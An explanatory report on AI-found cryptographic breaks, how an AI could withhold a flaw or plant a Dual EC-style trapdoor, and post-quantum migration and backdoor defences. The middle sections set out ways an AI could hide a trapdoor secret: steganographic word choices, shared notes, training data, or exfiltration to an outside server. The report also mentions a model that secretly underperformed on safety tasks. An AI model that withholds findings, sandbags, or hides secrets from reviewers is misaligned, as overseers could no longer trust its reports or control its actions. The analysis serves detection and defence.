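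An AI could leave a cryptographic flaw unreported even if neither it nor any person meant to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A model with such safeguards might come across a flaw during other work and leave it out of its answer.

Nobody seems to have published an argument specifically on whether an AI could keep an access path to itself. The debate in late 2026 was about people keeping secrets. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain the labs were holding back major cryptographic discoveries, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026). The closest research programme is at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks for mathematical proofs of what monitors can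 and cannot detect, including whether models can hide information in their outputs and when people can discover a backdoor.

### Ability and opportunity

Building a trapdoor is easy. To make one like the NSA's in the Dual EC random number generator, a program picks a random number and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it, which takes a fraction of a second. Any model that writes competent cryptographic code could do this.

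Finding a latent weakness is much harder, but models have done it. Claude broke HAWK with an attack that specialists had missed, even though they knew most of the ideas behind it. Unreleased models have since found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. He says the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

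Lack of opportunity is a bigger obstacle, because a search like this is expensive. Claude wrote about a billion tokens while improving the attack on seven-round AES, and it kept trying only because a researcher insisted. A model helping a customer with a login page does no work on that scale. It might still notice an easy flaw in a little-studied design, since two models found the flaw in SpoC within two hours. But an unreported break of P-256 would almost certainly require a long search that somebody had paid for.

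The labs have recently restricted such searches. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring and discrete logarithms. VandeHei writes that the government asked the labs to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. A pause gives models fewer chances to find a weakness and conceal it. But if a model has already done so, a pause makes it less likely that anyone else will find and report the same weakness.

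To plant a trapdoor, an AI needs to make a choice that people accept without asking for a reason. This is now difficult in a published standard, because cryptographers learned from Dual EC to ask where constants come from. A programming assistant makes such choices all the time, such as which random number generator to call or which checks to include, but most of them affect a single company's product rather than the whole internet.

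### What reviewers could notice

A latent weakness leaves nothing in the product for a reviewer to find. P-256 looks the same whether or not someone knows how to break it, so the only evidence would be in the records of the model's work.

Those records can be very detailed. Anthropic published the reasoning that Claude wrote while it found the central idea of the AES attack, including the proposals it rejected. But somebody has to read the records. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, at three-quarters of a word per token, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 years of full-time work to read them all. In practice, other software has to do most of the reading and flag passages for people to check.

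Even a careful reader might not be able to tell whether a model withheld an attack or simply missed it. The copy of Claude that wrongly rejected the key idea for the HAWK attack probably made an ordinary mistake, but a model withholding the attack could have written the same thing. Few people would investigate an idea that a model had dismissed. Nasr and Carlini spent several hundred hours checking the AES attack even though they had the model's full description of it and its claim that it worked.

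OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had secretly underperformed on some safety research tasks. This makes it more believable that an AI would deliberately withhold a discovery, although doing a task badly is much easier than finding a major attack and hiding it.

There is also good evidence that models don't routinely keep valuable attacks to themselves. When the labs asked their models to look for weaknesses, the models described what they found, and the labs reported it to the government. A weakness in widely used cryptography is the kind of finding the models would have kept if they routinely hid valuable attacks. But these cases can't show how often models report what they find, because nobody can count the findings that a model never mentioned.

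A planted trapdoor is easier to catch because reviewers can ask where a constant came from and search the model's records. To build the trapdoor described above, the model has to choose d and multiply a curve point by it. If it runs a program to do this, the program will normally appear in the log. To do the calculation without writing anything down, the model would have to perform up to about 500 operations on curve points, each involving several multiplications of numbers up to 78 digits long.

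### How long a weakness would stay exclusive

In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and the cryptographer Alfred Menezes considered a human version of this problem. They argued that the NSA would be unwise to promote a system it knew was mathematically weak, because outside critics and hostile governments would probably find the weakness too. Dual EC did not carry this risk, because only someone who knew the secret number could use the backdoor.

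The same problem affects anyone who plants a trapdoor by relying on mathematics that other people haven't discovered. Some cryptographers had suspected the NSA of doing this with P-256, by trying many seeds until one produced a curve it knew how to break. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that if the NSA had tried about 2^48 seeds, roughly one curve in 2^48 would have to be weak for it to expect to find one. There are about 2^257 curves, so about 2^209 would be weak. They thought it highly unlikely that mathematicians outside the NSA would have missed such a huge class of weak curves for 18 years.

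Bernstein and Lange later pointed out a method that needs only about 2^61 weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes accepted the criticism but estimated that the method would take at least 2^86 bit operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, credits work by Anthropic researchers in October with finally clearing the agency of this suspicion. The curves could still have an undiscovered weakness that nobody planted.

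AI has made it harder to keep a mathematical discovery exclusive, because labs with similar models often reach the same results at about the same time. Models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November both companies released proofs of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture is that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than a similar function, the determinant. Anthropic proved that the number of operations needed for the permanent of an n-by-n table grows at least as fast as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different bounds suggest that OpenAI did not simply copy Anthropic's proof.

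The weakness in elliptic curves seems to have followed the same pattern, since OpenAI largely reproduced Anthropic's finding a month later, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026). The companies say they made their discoveries separately, but OpenAI's researchers may have heard that there was something to find, which would have given them a reason to pay for a search. If a model had kept its finding secret, other labs would not have had that hint.

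Exclusive knowledge of a weakness could disappear quickly. If five labs each have a 2% chance per month of finding a particular weakness, the chance that none of them has found it after a year is 0.98^60, or about 30%. If each lab's monthly chance is 10%, the chance that none has found it falls to about 0.2%.

Wang probably overstates the case in saying that "there are no maths secrets anymore" and expecting a Chinese model to find any such result within months to a year. None of the six models that attacked the AIMer signature scheme rediscovered the best human method. Newer models would probably do better, but some discoveries may still stay exclusive for years. The examples above also include only discoveries that became public, which makes rediscovery look more common than it is.

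### Where a model would keep the secret

A planted trapdoor could remain exclusive for much longer, but only if the AI can keep the secret. The number that opens a Dual EC backdoor on P-256 has up to 78 digits, which a person could write down and put in a safe. But a language model's weights don't normally change while it works, and a new session starts without the text of the old one. Unless the number survives elsewhere, nobody can use the trapdoor, including the model that planted it.

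The simplest place for an AI to keep an access path is a file. Groups of agents already keep notes for each other. The copy of Claude that found the central idea for the AES attack first read what earlier agents had discovered, then wrote a report that later agents used. But the researchers could also read those notes.

A model might instead hide the number in ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. At 256 points in a long document, it could choose between two equally suitable words, like "big" and "large", with each choice representing one bit. To recover the number, a later copy would need a rule for finding those words. If every copy would use the same rule without being told, an investigator could ask a copy what the rule was. If the rule depended on a secret key, the model would again need somewhere to store a secret.

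The model could try to avoid storage by choosing a number that later copies can work out again. It could hash a phrase and use the result as d. A later copy could then guess phrases and check whether each resulting number turns Q into P. But if a new copy picks the right phrase once in a thousand attempts, an investigator running the same model would also need about a thousand attempts. The trapdoor would therefore have only about ten bits of security against the company that owns the model.

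People make this mistake too. On 29 November, Charles Hoskinson, a blockchain entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, posted a hash of its title. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, someone had recovered the title by the next morning, presumably by hashing guesses until one matched.

The weights are the model's only built-in lasting memory, and they have plenty of room for a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a proof by Klivans and Servedio that a network with only two layers can carry out the decryption step of a lattice scheme, with the secret key built in. But a model can't usually edit its own weights, so the key would have to enter them through training, perhaps because the company trained a later model on documents the earlier one had written. Those documents would probably have to repeat the key many times, and anyone who searched the training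 data for long repeated strings would find it.

An agent with internet access could also send the number to an outside server. This seems the most workable option, but the agent would need an account there, and a later copy would need to know where the server is and how to log in. Investigators could trace the connection.

An AI doesn't have to store a latent weakness, because another copy, or a later model with completely different weights, can find it again. Given a hint as short as "replace ζ with −ζ", a new copy could probably find the HAWK attack much faster than the first one did. Without a hint or a researcher to keep it going, it might not find the attack at all.

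But if a new copy can find the weakness without help, a rival lab with a similar model probably can too. Similarly, if copies can work out a trapdoor secret again, anyone who has the weights probably can too. The last two conditions are therefore hard to meet together, because whatever makes the path easy for a later copy to recover also makes it easier for other people to find.

Using the path also takes resources, and how much depends on the backdoor. Someone who knows the secret behind a Dual EC backdoor can use it in seconds on an ordinary computer. But if the rumours about P-256 are right, recovering one key within a year could take about 230 megawatts, and no model could use that much without the data centre's owners noticing.

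An unreported latent weakness is therefore more likely to exist than a trapdoor in widely used software with its secret on an outside server. But other people would probably find the weakness, and the AI might not have the resources to use it. The trapdoor would take fewer resources to use and would stay exclusive to the AI for longer, but it would leave far more evidence.

### Did the NSA keep a secret like this?

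Some people suspect that the NSA has already done what the hypothetical describes. Wang theorizes that by 2015 the agency knew of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves, and that the AI labs have now rediscovered it.

In August 2015, citing progress in quantum computing, the NSA advised suppliers still using RSA not to spend much money on moving to elliptic curves and to prepare for post-quantum methods instead. Koblitz and Menezes found this puzzling. A common forecast at the time gave a 50% chance of a practical quantum computer within 15 years, so people would need elliptic curves for a long time, and a large quantum computer would break RSA as well.

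The NSA's new list of approved algorithms dropped P-256 but included P-384 and 3072-bit RSA, which are usually estimated to have 192 and 128 bits of security. Koblitz and Menezes considered whether the agency might know of a cube-root attack like the one rumoured in 2026. Such an attack would reduce P-384 to 128 bits, the same as RSA-3072.

In an earlier case, the NSA probably knew about a weakness in its own hash function years before outside researchers found it. The agency proposed the function, now called SHA-0, in 1993 and made a small change two years later without explaining why. About a decade after that, outside researchers found a fast way to produce collisions in SHA-0, but the attack did not work on the revised version, SHA-1.

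Wang adds that the NSA still accepted P-384 as a temporary option in December 2026. New attacks tend to improve, so he thinks the agency must have studied this one for years to be confident that it won't extend to larger curves. He also points out that the NSA had opposed hybrid schemes, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method. That opposition would make more sense if the agency already knew that the curve added little protection. According to Wang, Menezes himself now suspects that the agency knew.

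There are more ordinary explanations for most of this. The NSA's earlier list approved P-256 for Secret information and P-384 for Top Secret. The 2015 list covered everything up to Top Secret, so the agency may have dropped P-256 because it was merging the two levels. That doesn't explain why it accepted RSA-3072, but the agency had been making allowances for organisations with older RSA equipment since 2010. The agency also doesn't need much confidence in P-384 to accept it as a stopgap in 2026, if the alternative is to leave systems with no approved option until they can switch. int08h describes the agency as having a "newfound love" of hybrids, which doesn't fit Wang's explanation for its earlier opposition to them.

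Koblitz and Menezes also suggest a political motive. After the Dual EC scandal, the NSA may have wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves because people would distrust whatever it said about them. The agency released its 2015 statement without consulting NIST, and even researchers in its own defensive division were surprised. This suggests the reasons were not mainly technical, although a closely guarded discovery could have caused the same surprise.

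The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 contain no sign that the NSA was ahead of outside researchers on elliptic curves. The agency had also promoted the curves for two decades, and in 2003 it paid $25 million to license 26 patents on them. This evidence makes it unlikely that the NSA knew of a weakness early on, but it doesn't rule out a discovery after the leaks, shortly before August 2015.

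Whoever started the December 2026 rumour about a cube-root attack may have got the idea from Koblitz and Menezes, who had discussed that exact possibility in public years earlier, so the rumour doesn't confirm the theory. Soghoian writes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. The theory is plausible, but the NSA's public actions can be explained without it.

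If this is true, a human organisation kept a mathematical weakness secret for at least 11 years. But the NSA has archives, experienced staff and enormous computers, while an AI has only what its operators provide. The NSA also had to protect its own users, and its advice to them gave outsiders a clue that an AI would not leave if it said nothing about which curves to use.

### What a model's silence is worth

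When Anthropic announced the attack on seven-round AES, Aumasson suggested it was perhaps more significant that the model had found no stronger attack, let alone one on the full cipher. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the model was to find such an attack if one existed, and then to report it.

It also depends on how likely a flaw was in the first place. People only suspect that the problems behind encryption are hard (benwr, 2026, *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*), so that probability is above zero, but nobody knows what it is.

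Suppose there is a 20% chance that a particular scheme has a serious flaw. A model looks for one and reports nothing. Let f be the chance that the model finds the flaw if it exists, and r the chance that it reports a flaw it has found. If the flaw exists, the model stays silent with probability 1 − fr. If there is no flaw, it is always silent, ignoring false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flaw exists after the model has reported nothing is

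0.2(1 − fr) / [0.2(1 − fr) + 0.8].

The table shows the result for several assumed values of f and r.

| Chance that the model finds an existing flaw | Always reports | Reports half the time | Never reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.9% | 17.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 20% |

If a model has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, its silence lowers the probability that the flaw exists only from 20% to 14.9%, even if the model is completely honest. Honesty makes little difference here because the model would usually have nothing to hide. It matters much more when the model has a 90% chance of finding the flaw. If that model reports only half of what it finds, there is still a 12.1% chance that the flaw exists when it reports nothing, and in most of those cases the model has found the flaw and kept quiet. As models get better at cryptanalysis, their silence could become much stronger evidence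 of security, but only if people have good reason to believe that the models report what they find.

Repeating the search with the same model provides less evidence than independent runs would, because copies of a model tend to fail for the same reasons. If ten runs were independent, each with a 30% chance of success and honest reporting, and all ten reported nothing, the probability would fall from 20% to 0.7%. Claude's first runs on AES gave up, and further runs would probably have done the same if the researcher hadn't intervened. A model from another company provides a more independent check, although it may have learned the same assumptions from the same papers.

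A lack of published results is more informative when it is unusual. On 28 November, Cook (2026) noted in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the areas of mathematics with recently published AI-assisted proofs. He called this some evidence that the labs were holding back dangerous results, but he also gave a reason for doubt. Proving something most mathematicians already believe doesn't break any encryption, whereas an attack needs a new idea. Four days later, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use.

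## Replacing weak cryptography and preventing backdoors

Nobody can prove that an AI is not hiding an attack it has found, but organisations can replace the cryptography that such an attack would probably target. They can also make it harder for a person or an AI to plant a flaw in the replacement.

### The four stages of a migration

Replacing weak cryptography starts with a list of where the organisation uses each algorithm. A bank will find public-key cryptography in its website, staff logins, cash machines, backups and many suppliers' products. For each use, it needs to know how long the data must stay secret and whether anyone can update the equipment. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) quotes the security consultant John Strand, who would also list algorithms the organisation used in the past, because thieves may still hold stolen data encrypted with them.

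The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for deciding what is urgent. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old method. If

x + y > z,

the attacker will be able to read some of the data too early. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years, its migration takes four, and an attack becomes affordable in ten. A record sent at the end of year 4 should stay secret until year 29, but an attacker who recorded it can read it in year 10.

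Key exchange therefore comes second. A new method protects a connection as soon as both ends support it, and older browsers can still connect using the old one. Every month of delay adds to the traffic that an attacker can record now and decrypt later.

Signatures and certificates come third. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the key, so most planners had postponed this stage until quantum computers were closer. An attack that runs on ordinary computers would take away that extra time, and Valsorda now treats signatures as urgent too.

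The last stage is to switch off the old options. In 2015 the Logjam attack showed the danger of leaving them on. About 8% of popular websites still accepted 512-bit Diffie-Hellman, a leftover from American export rules of the 1990s. An attacker on the network could change a browser's opening message so that the server chose this option, then break the key within minutes. In TLS 1.3 the server's signature would reveal the change, unless the attacker could forge that signature.

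### Why signatures take longer

The keys at the top of the certificate system are called roots, and a browser trusts more than a hundred of them. Suppose the bank buys a new certificate that uses ML-DSA throughout, but an attacker has recovered the P-256 key of a different certificate authority. She writes a certificate with the bank's name and her own public key, signs it with the recovered key, and redirects a customer to her server. The browser receives only her certificate, which leads back to a root it trusts. If she can also get past the public certificate logs, the browser accepts her certificate, and the bank's new one doesn't protect the customer.

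Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that adding a new root prepares browsers and other programs for the switch, but they remain exposed until they stop trusting the old one. The bank can't remove the old root from its customers' browsers. Browser makers can, but if they do so before the websites that depend on it have new certificates, those sites stop working.

This is why Chrome won't ban certificate authorities' P-256 keys until March 2027. After that, visitors to an affected site will see a full-page warning, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is dropping the standard too.

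The size of the replacement signatures and keys is another obstacle. Opening a secure website typically involves sending five signatures and two public keys. With P-256, each takes 64 bytes, for a total of 448 bytes. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key takes 1,312, according to Regenscheid (2026) of NIST, for a total of 14,724 bytes.

Browser makers plan to avoid most of this with Merkle Tree Certificates. A certificate authority takes a batch of perhaps a million certificates, hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. It signs only that hash, which browsers download in advance. A website then sends its certificate with 20 hashes, one for each level, so that the browser can recalculate the top hash and compare it with the one it downloaded. The 20 hashes take 640 bytes, and an ML-DSA public key and one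 signature for the connection bring the total to 4,372 bytes. Google expects authorities to offer these certificates very early in 2027.

### How a hybrid key exchange works

For key exchange, the most widely available post-quantum option is a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. It combines X25519, which is Diffie-Hellman on Curve25519, with ML-KEM-768, the middle of ML-KEM's three parameter sets.

1. The browser sends a 32-byte X25519 key share and a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key.
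2. The server uses that public key to send back a fresh secret in encrypted form, which takes 1,088 bytes. It also sends its own 32-byte X25519 share.
3. Each side now has two 32-byte secrets, one from each method. It joins them end to end and hashes the result, together with the messages exchanged so far, to produce the keys for the session.

An attacker who breaks only X25519 or only ML-KEM learns half the input to the hash. She still has to find the other 256 bits, and knowing half the input doesn't give her half the key, because any change to the input changes the output unpredictably.

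The key's security depends on how the software combines the secrets. If it took 64 bits of an AES-128 key from each method, an attacker who broke one method would have only 2^64 keys left to try, and the fast machine in the first section could try them all in 18 seconds.

The hybrid sends 2,336 bytes in total, compared with 64 for X25519 alone. Few customers would notice the added time, because the ML-KEM calculations take less than a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary desktop processor and the extra data takes about 1.8 milliseconds to send at 10 megabits a second.

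### The argument over hybrids

The main argument for hybrids is that post-quantum schemes are new. Schneier was surprised that the NSA wanted such a quick move to relatively new algorithms. In *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026), Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, said that every round of evaluation so far had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. A hybrid also protects against a programming mistake in new ML-KEM code, as long as the mistake doesn't expose the rest of the program.

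Critics reply that hybrids require writing and testing more code, and that the elliptic curve adds no protection against a quantum computer. The NSA long agreed, but in December it told operators who need a hybrid to follow a published internet standard, RFC 10024. Valsorda takes this as permission to use X25519MLKEM768, and as a sign that the agency had opposed hybrids only to keep things simple.

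The reported weakness in 256-bit curves makes including one in the hybrid less valuable, but probably still worthwhile. If breaking one key costs $100 million, an attacker who found a cheap way to break ML-KEM would still have to spend that much on each session. The curve accounts for only 64 of the hybrid's 2,336 bytes.

Rules for phasing out elliptic curves could have accidentally ruled out hybrids, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum scheme. In a discussion of NIST's draft timetable, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), Daniel Bernstein asked whether the dates also applied to hybrids. One participant thought a hybrid would stay acceptable but get no credit for its curve after 2035. Another thought the curve would be forbidden even in a hybrid. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the final version confirms a way for hybrid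 key exchange to pass government certification.

Hybrid signatures need more care because the program checking them must require both component signatures to be valid. If it accepts either one alone, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker one. Valsorda recommends a new type of SSH login key that pairs ML-DSA with Ed25519.

### Deadlines and progress

| Date | Who | What is due |
|---|---|---|
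| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | New purchases must use post-quantum algorithms |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome | End of trust in certificate authorities' P-256 keys |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Migration of their own systems |
| 2029 | Google | Migration of its own systems |
| End of 2030 | US federal systems of high value or impact | Post-quantum key exchange |
| End of 2030 | UK | The most important migration work |
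| End of 2031 | US federal systems of high value or impact | Post-quantum signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST | Ban on RSA and elliptic curves under its standards |

Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the purchasing rule and Google's target. Sources disagree on the federal deadline. Otto and Johnson give 2030 for the whole government, while Matishak and Martin write that President Trump's June order sets an overall deadline of 2035, with the earlier dates for the most important systems. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) supports Matishak and Martin's account.

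These dates may soon change, because on 3 December NIST promised a "more aggressive" timetable for retiring older algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to replace their weak cryptography, and now intend to finish with their critical systems before the rest. Both companies know how the unpublished attack works, so their new target suggests that they consider it serious but don't expect it to become cheap to carry out within weeks.

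Organisations that can't use ML-DSA yet have two main stopgaps, RSA-3072 and P-384. Ivezic says NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size, including these two, after 2030, meaning that people may still use them but must accept the risk. Stern (2026) gives the largest versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, as the long-term choices for national security systems.

Progress is very uneven. Most of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, largely because a few browser makers and hosting companies could switch it on for everyone. Certificates have barely started to change. The head of the security company Artemis told Hale that 95% of the certificates it sees are RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum, though that covers only its own customers. The high share of RSA suggests that an attack limited to elliptic curves would leave most of those customers' own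 keys safe, but an attacker could still impersonate them through another certificate authority's root.

### Moving fast without breaking things

The NSA's advice has six steps: make the inventory, move to TLS 1.3, set up post-quantum certificate authorities, replace certificates and software-signing keys, update software and firmware, and deal with whatever can't be upgraded. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that some steps depend on earlier ones, since nobody can issue the new certificates before the new authorities exist. It warns that organisations should start immediately but not rush to finish, because equipment that isn't ready will fail.

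When Chrome turned on a hybrid key exchange by default in 2024, the larger key share often pushed the browser's first message from one network packet into two. The standard had always allowed longer messages, but some servers and firewalls had only ever received that message in one packet and couldn't handle the second, so connections failed.

Retiring old root certificates also causes problems. When a widely used one expired in September 2021, some websites and services stopped working for people with older software, even though the expiry date had been known for years.

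Moving slowly also has drawbacks. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's address book. US agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, but nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without it. A shortage of certified products may also hold agencies back. According to R Street Institute, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers look for by September 2026.

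For most organisations, the sensible course is to test hybrid key exchange and turn it on now, and to plan the certificate change carefully. Otto quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, who likewise recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

### Planning for the next replacement

CIRG recommends that organisations choose the highest security level each application can support and design systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly. It also recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if those schemes are less efficient.

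X25519MLKEM768 is no stronger against a quantum computer than ML-KEM alone, so a hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would do better. HQC, which NIST chose as a backup in 2025, relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. Its smallest version sends about 6,700 bytes per exchange, compared with 1,568 for the smallest ML-KEM. For signatures, NIST has already standardised SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on a hash function. Its smallest signature is 7,856 bytes, which is awkward for websites but acceptable for a software update of several hundred megabytes.

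Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a scheme quickly. In practice, programs read the choice of algorithm from a setting, messages have room for longer keys, and someone has rehearsed the change. Each extra algorithm a system supports is also another one an attacker could force it to use, as Logjam showed, so agility has to include removing algorithms as well as adding them.

Hardware is the hardest part, because some devices can't change the algorithm that checks their software. Hurst suggests that buyers ask the vendor to demonstrate such a change. If it would require replacing the circuit board, buyers can still choose a different product.

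### Which defences would have caught past flaws?

New standards and code also give people new chances to plant backdoors. The table shows how five defences apply to three known flaws and to the rumoured weakness in P-256.

| Defence | Dual EC's secret number | XZ Utils backdoor | wolfSSL accepting forged certificates | Weak mathematics in P-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants from a public rule | Prevents it | No help | No help | No help |
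| Comparing independent implementations | No help | Unlikely to help | Works if the tests include forged certificates | No help |
| Rebuilding programs from public source | No help | Works if the source is the public code history | No help | No help |
| Proving that code matches its specification | No help | Works only if the proof covers everything the login server loads | Works if the specification requires the check | No help |
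| Review by several AI models | Would probably question Q | Might notice | Claude found it | Only if a model finds the attack |

### Constants that nobody could choose

A public rule for generating constants doesn't prevent a backdoor if the designer can try many rules in private, as the BADA55 curves showed. She can't do this if she must first publish the rule and then take the starting value from an event she can't control. In 2016, a group of French cryptographers did something similar, generating a curve from lottery draws in several countries.

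ML-KEM avoids most of the problem because it has no fixed table of numbers, shared by all users, that a designer could rig. Whoever creates a key picks a new random seed, and both sides expand it into the large table that the scheme needs.

These safeguards don't protect against a weakness in the whole family of schemes. For example, an attack that works on all elliptic curves of a given size also works on one that was chosen honestly.

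### Independent implementations and reproducible builds

Two teams can write the same algorithm separately and check that both programs give identical results. This catches many mistakes, and it catches a backdoor in one program if the backdoor changes that program's normal output. It can't catch a fault in the standard, because every program that follows the standard will share the fault, as with the backdoor in Dual EC. Teams also tend to make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs written from one specification. At least two programs failed in more than a thousand of the tests, far more than chance would explain.

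Random numbers make comparison harder, because two correct programs will produce different signatures for the same message. The kleptographic devices described earlier hide their leaks in these numbers. Some signature schemes, including Ed25519, instead calculate the number, called a nonce, from the private key and the message. Two correct programs must then produce the same signature, so a tester who knows the key can detect any difference, but would still miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret trigger.

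Reproducible builds let people check whether a published program matches its source code. Users usually download the finished program rather than the source, and someone could tamper with it in between. When a build is reproducible, several people can build the same source on separate machines, get identical files, and compare them with the published program. Rebuilding XZ from its release package would have reproduced the backdoor, but comparing the result with a build from the public code history would have exposed the difference.

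The compiler, the program that does the building, could also be at fault. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the login program and into every new copy of the compiler, leaving no trace in the source code of either. David Wheeler later developed a test for this. You compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the final file differs from the suspect compiler, the difference needs explaining. The test misses a backdoor only if both compilers contain it.

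### Proofs about code

A function that multiplies two 256-bit numbers has 2^512 possible inputs, so testing can cover almost none of them. With formal verification, a programmer writes down precisely what the function should do and proves that the code does this for every input, and a computer checks the proof. Chrome and Firefox use code verified this way for some of their elliptic-curve arithmetic.

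Related tools can show that a program never reads outside its memory, or that its running time doesn't depend on secret data. In 2023 the company Cryspen applied a timing check to Kyber and found a division that, on certain processors, took longer for some secret values than for others. Researchers later used flaws of this kind to recover keys in minutes or hours.

Proving code correct has taken a lot of work. Verifying about 8,700 lines of an operating system called seL4, completed in 2009, took around 20 person-years. AI models that write machine-checkable proofs should greatly reduce this work, and nobody has to trust the model, because a small separate program checks each step. This makes verification especially useful for AI-written code. A model could not disguise its code well enough to hide a trigger that changes a verified function's output.

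People still have to read the specification. If it requires only that the nonce be between 1 and n − 1, a program can satisfy it and still leak the key through the nonces it generates. A proof also doesn't cover the chip's power use or any unverified code running alongside the program.

Above all, correct code can implement a weak scheme. If the rumoured attack on P-256 is real, a library proven to multiply points on the curve correctly still produces P-256 keys with about 85 bits of security, the same as any other library.

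### AI reviewers from different developers

AI models already find flaws that automated tests miss. Using models from several developers for review adds protection against a backdoored model. A model trained to insert a flaw might also approve it, but a model from an unrelated company is less likely to have had that training.

The benefit of using several reviewers depends on how different they are. Suppose each of three models misses 40% of planted flaws. If their mistakes were independent, only 6.4% of the flaws would get past all three. But half of each model's misses might be flaws that no current model would recognise, perhaps because all of them learned from the same textbooks and public code. These flaws would make up 20% of the total. Each model would also miss a quarter of the remaining 80%, and if those misses were independent, about 21% of all flaws would get past all three. A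 fourth model would barely reduce that figure, but a human specialist or a formal proof might catch some of the flaws that all the models miss.

Reviewers need to ask for the reasons behind design choices as well as look for errors. A model can't calculate the secret behind a constant like Dual EC's Q, but it can report that nobody has explained where the constant came from. The project's maintainers then have to reject the code until somebody explains it, which NIST failed to do with Dual EC.

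## Who decides when an AI-found break is published

A reviewer who finds a flaw in OpenSSL or wolfSSL reports it privately to the developers, then publishes the details once they have written a patch and users have had time to install it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Many also set a deadline so that the vendor can't stall. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days for a fix and publishes the details 30 days after the patch.

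Telling a vendor about a flaw privately and publishing it after 90 days works poorly for a broken algorithm. No single company can repair P-256, so a researcher would have to tell browser makers, certificate authorities, chip makers, banks and many governments, and a secret shared that widely would probably leak. Ninety days is also too short, because replacing an algorithm takes years. Even after everyone has switched, publishing the method would help people decrypt traffic recorded before the switch.

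Just knowing that an attack exists also helps others find it. In July 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky announced patches for a flaw in DNS, the internet's address book, and asked others not to speculate about the details for a month. Thirteen days later another researcher published a nearly correct guess, and a security company that knew the details accidentally confirmed it. Such news may help an AI searching for mathematical attacks even more. Claude at first gave up on AES because it believed there was nothing easy to find, and a model told that an attack exists has less reason to give up.

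### HAWK and the December findings

HAWK was an easy case because it had a known team of designers and no users to protect. Anthropic sent the designers the attack in June and published the method and code on 28 July, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Waiting longer would have gained little, because the attack relied on well-known tools that someone else could have combined.

The December weaknesses affect cryptography in current use. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported them to the US government and have consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Anthropic had known of the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October, so at least a month passed before the public warning on 2 December. VandeHei reports that the warning still came sooner than the companies had expected.

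Anthropic handled its lattice papers in a third way, by showing them to a panel of outside cryptographers first.

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | December weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected schemes in use? | No | Yes, but the attack is impractical | Yes |
| Who heard first outside the labs | The designers | Outside cryptographers, including CIRG | The US government |
| Wait before the method came out | Between four and eight weeks | Two weeks | Still secret |
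| Public check by outsiders | Confirmed within hours | Panel estimated the attack's cost | None |

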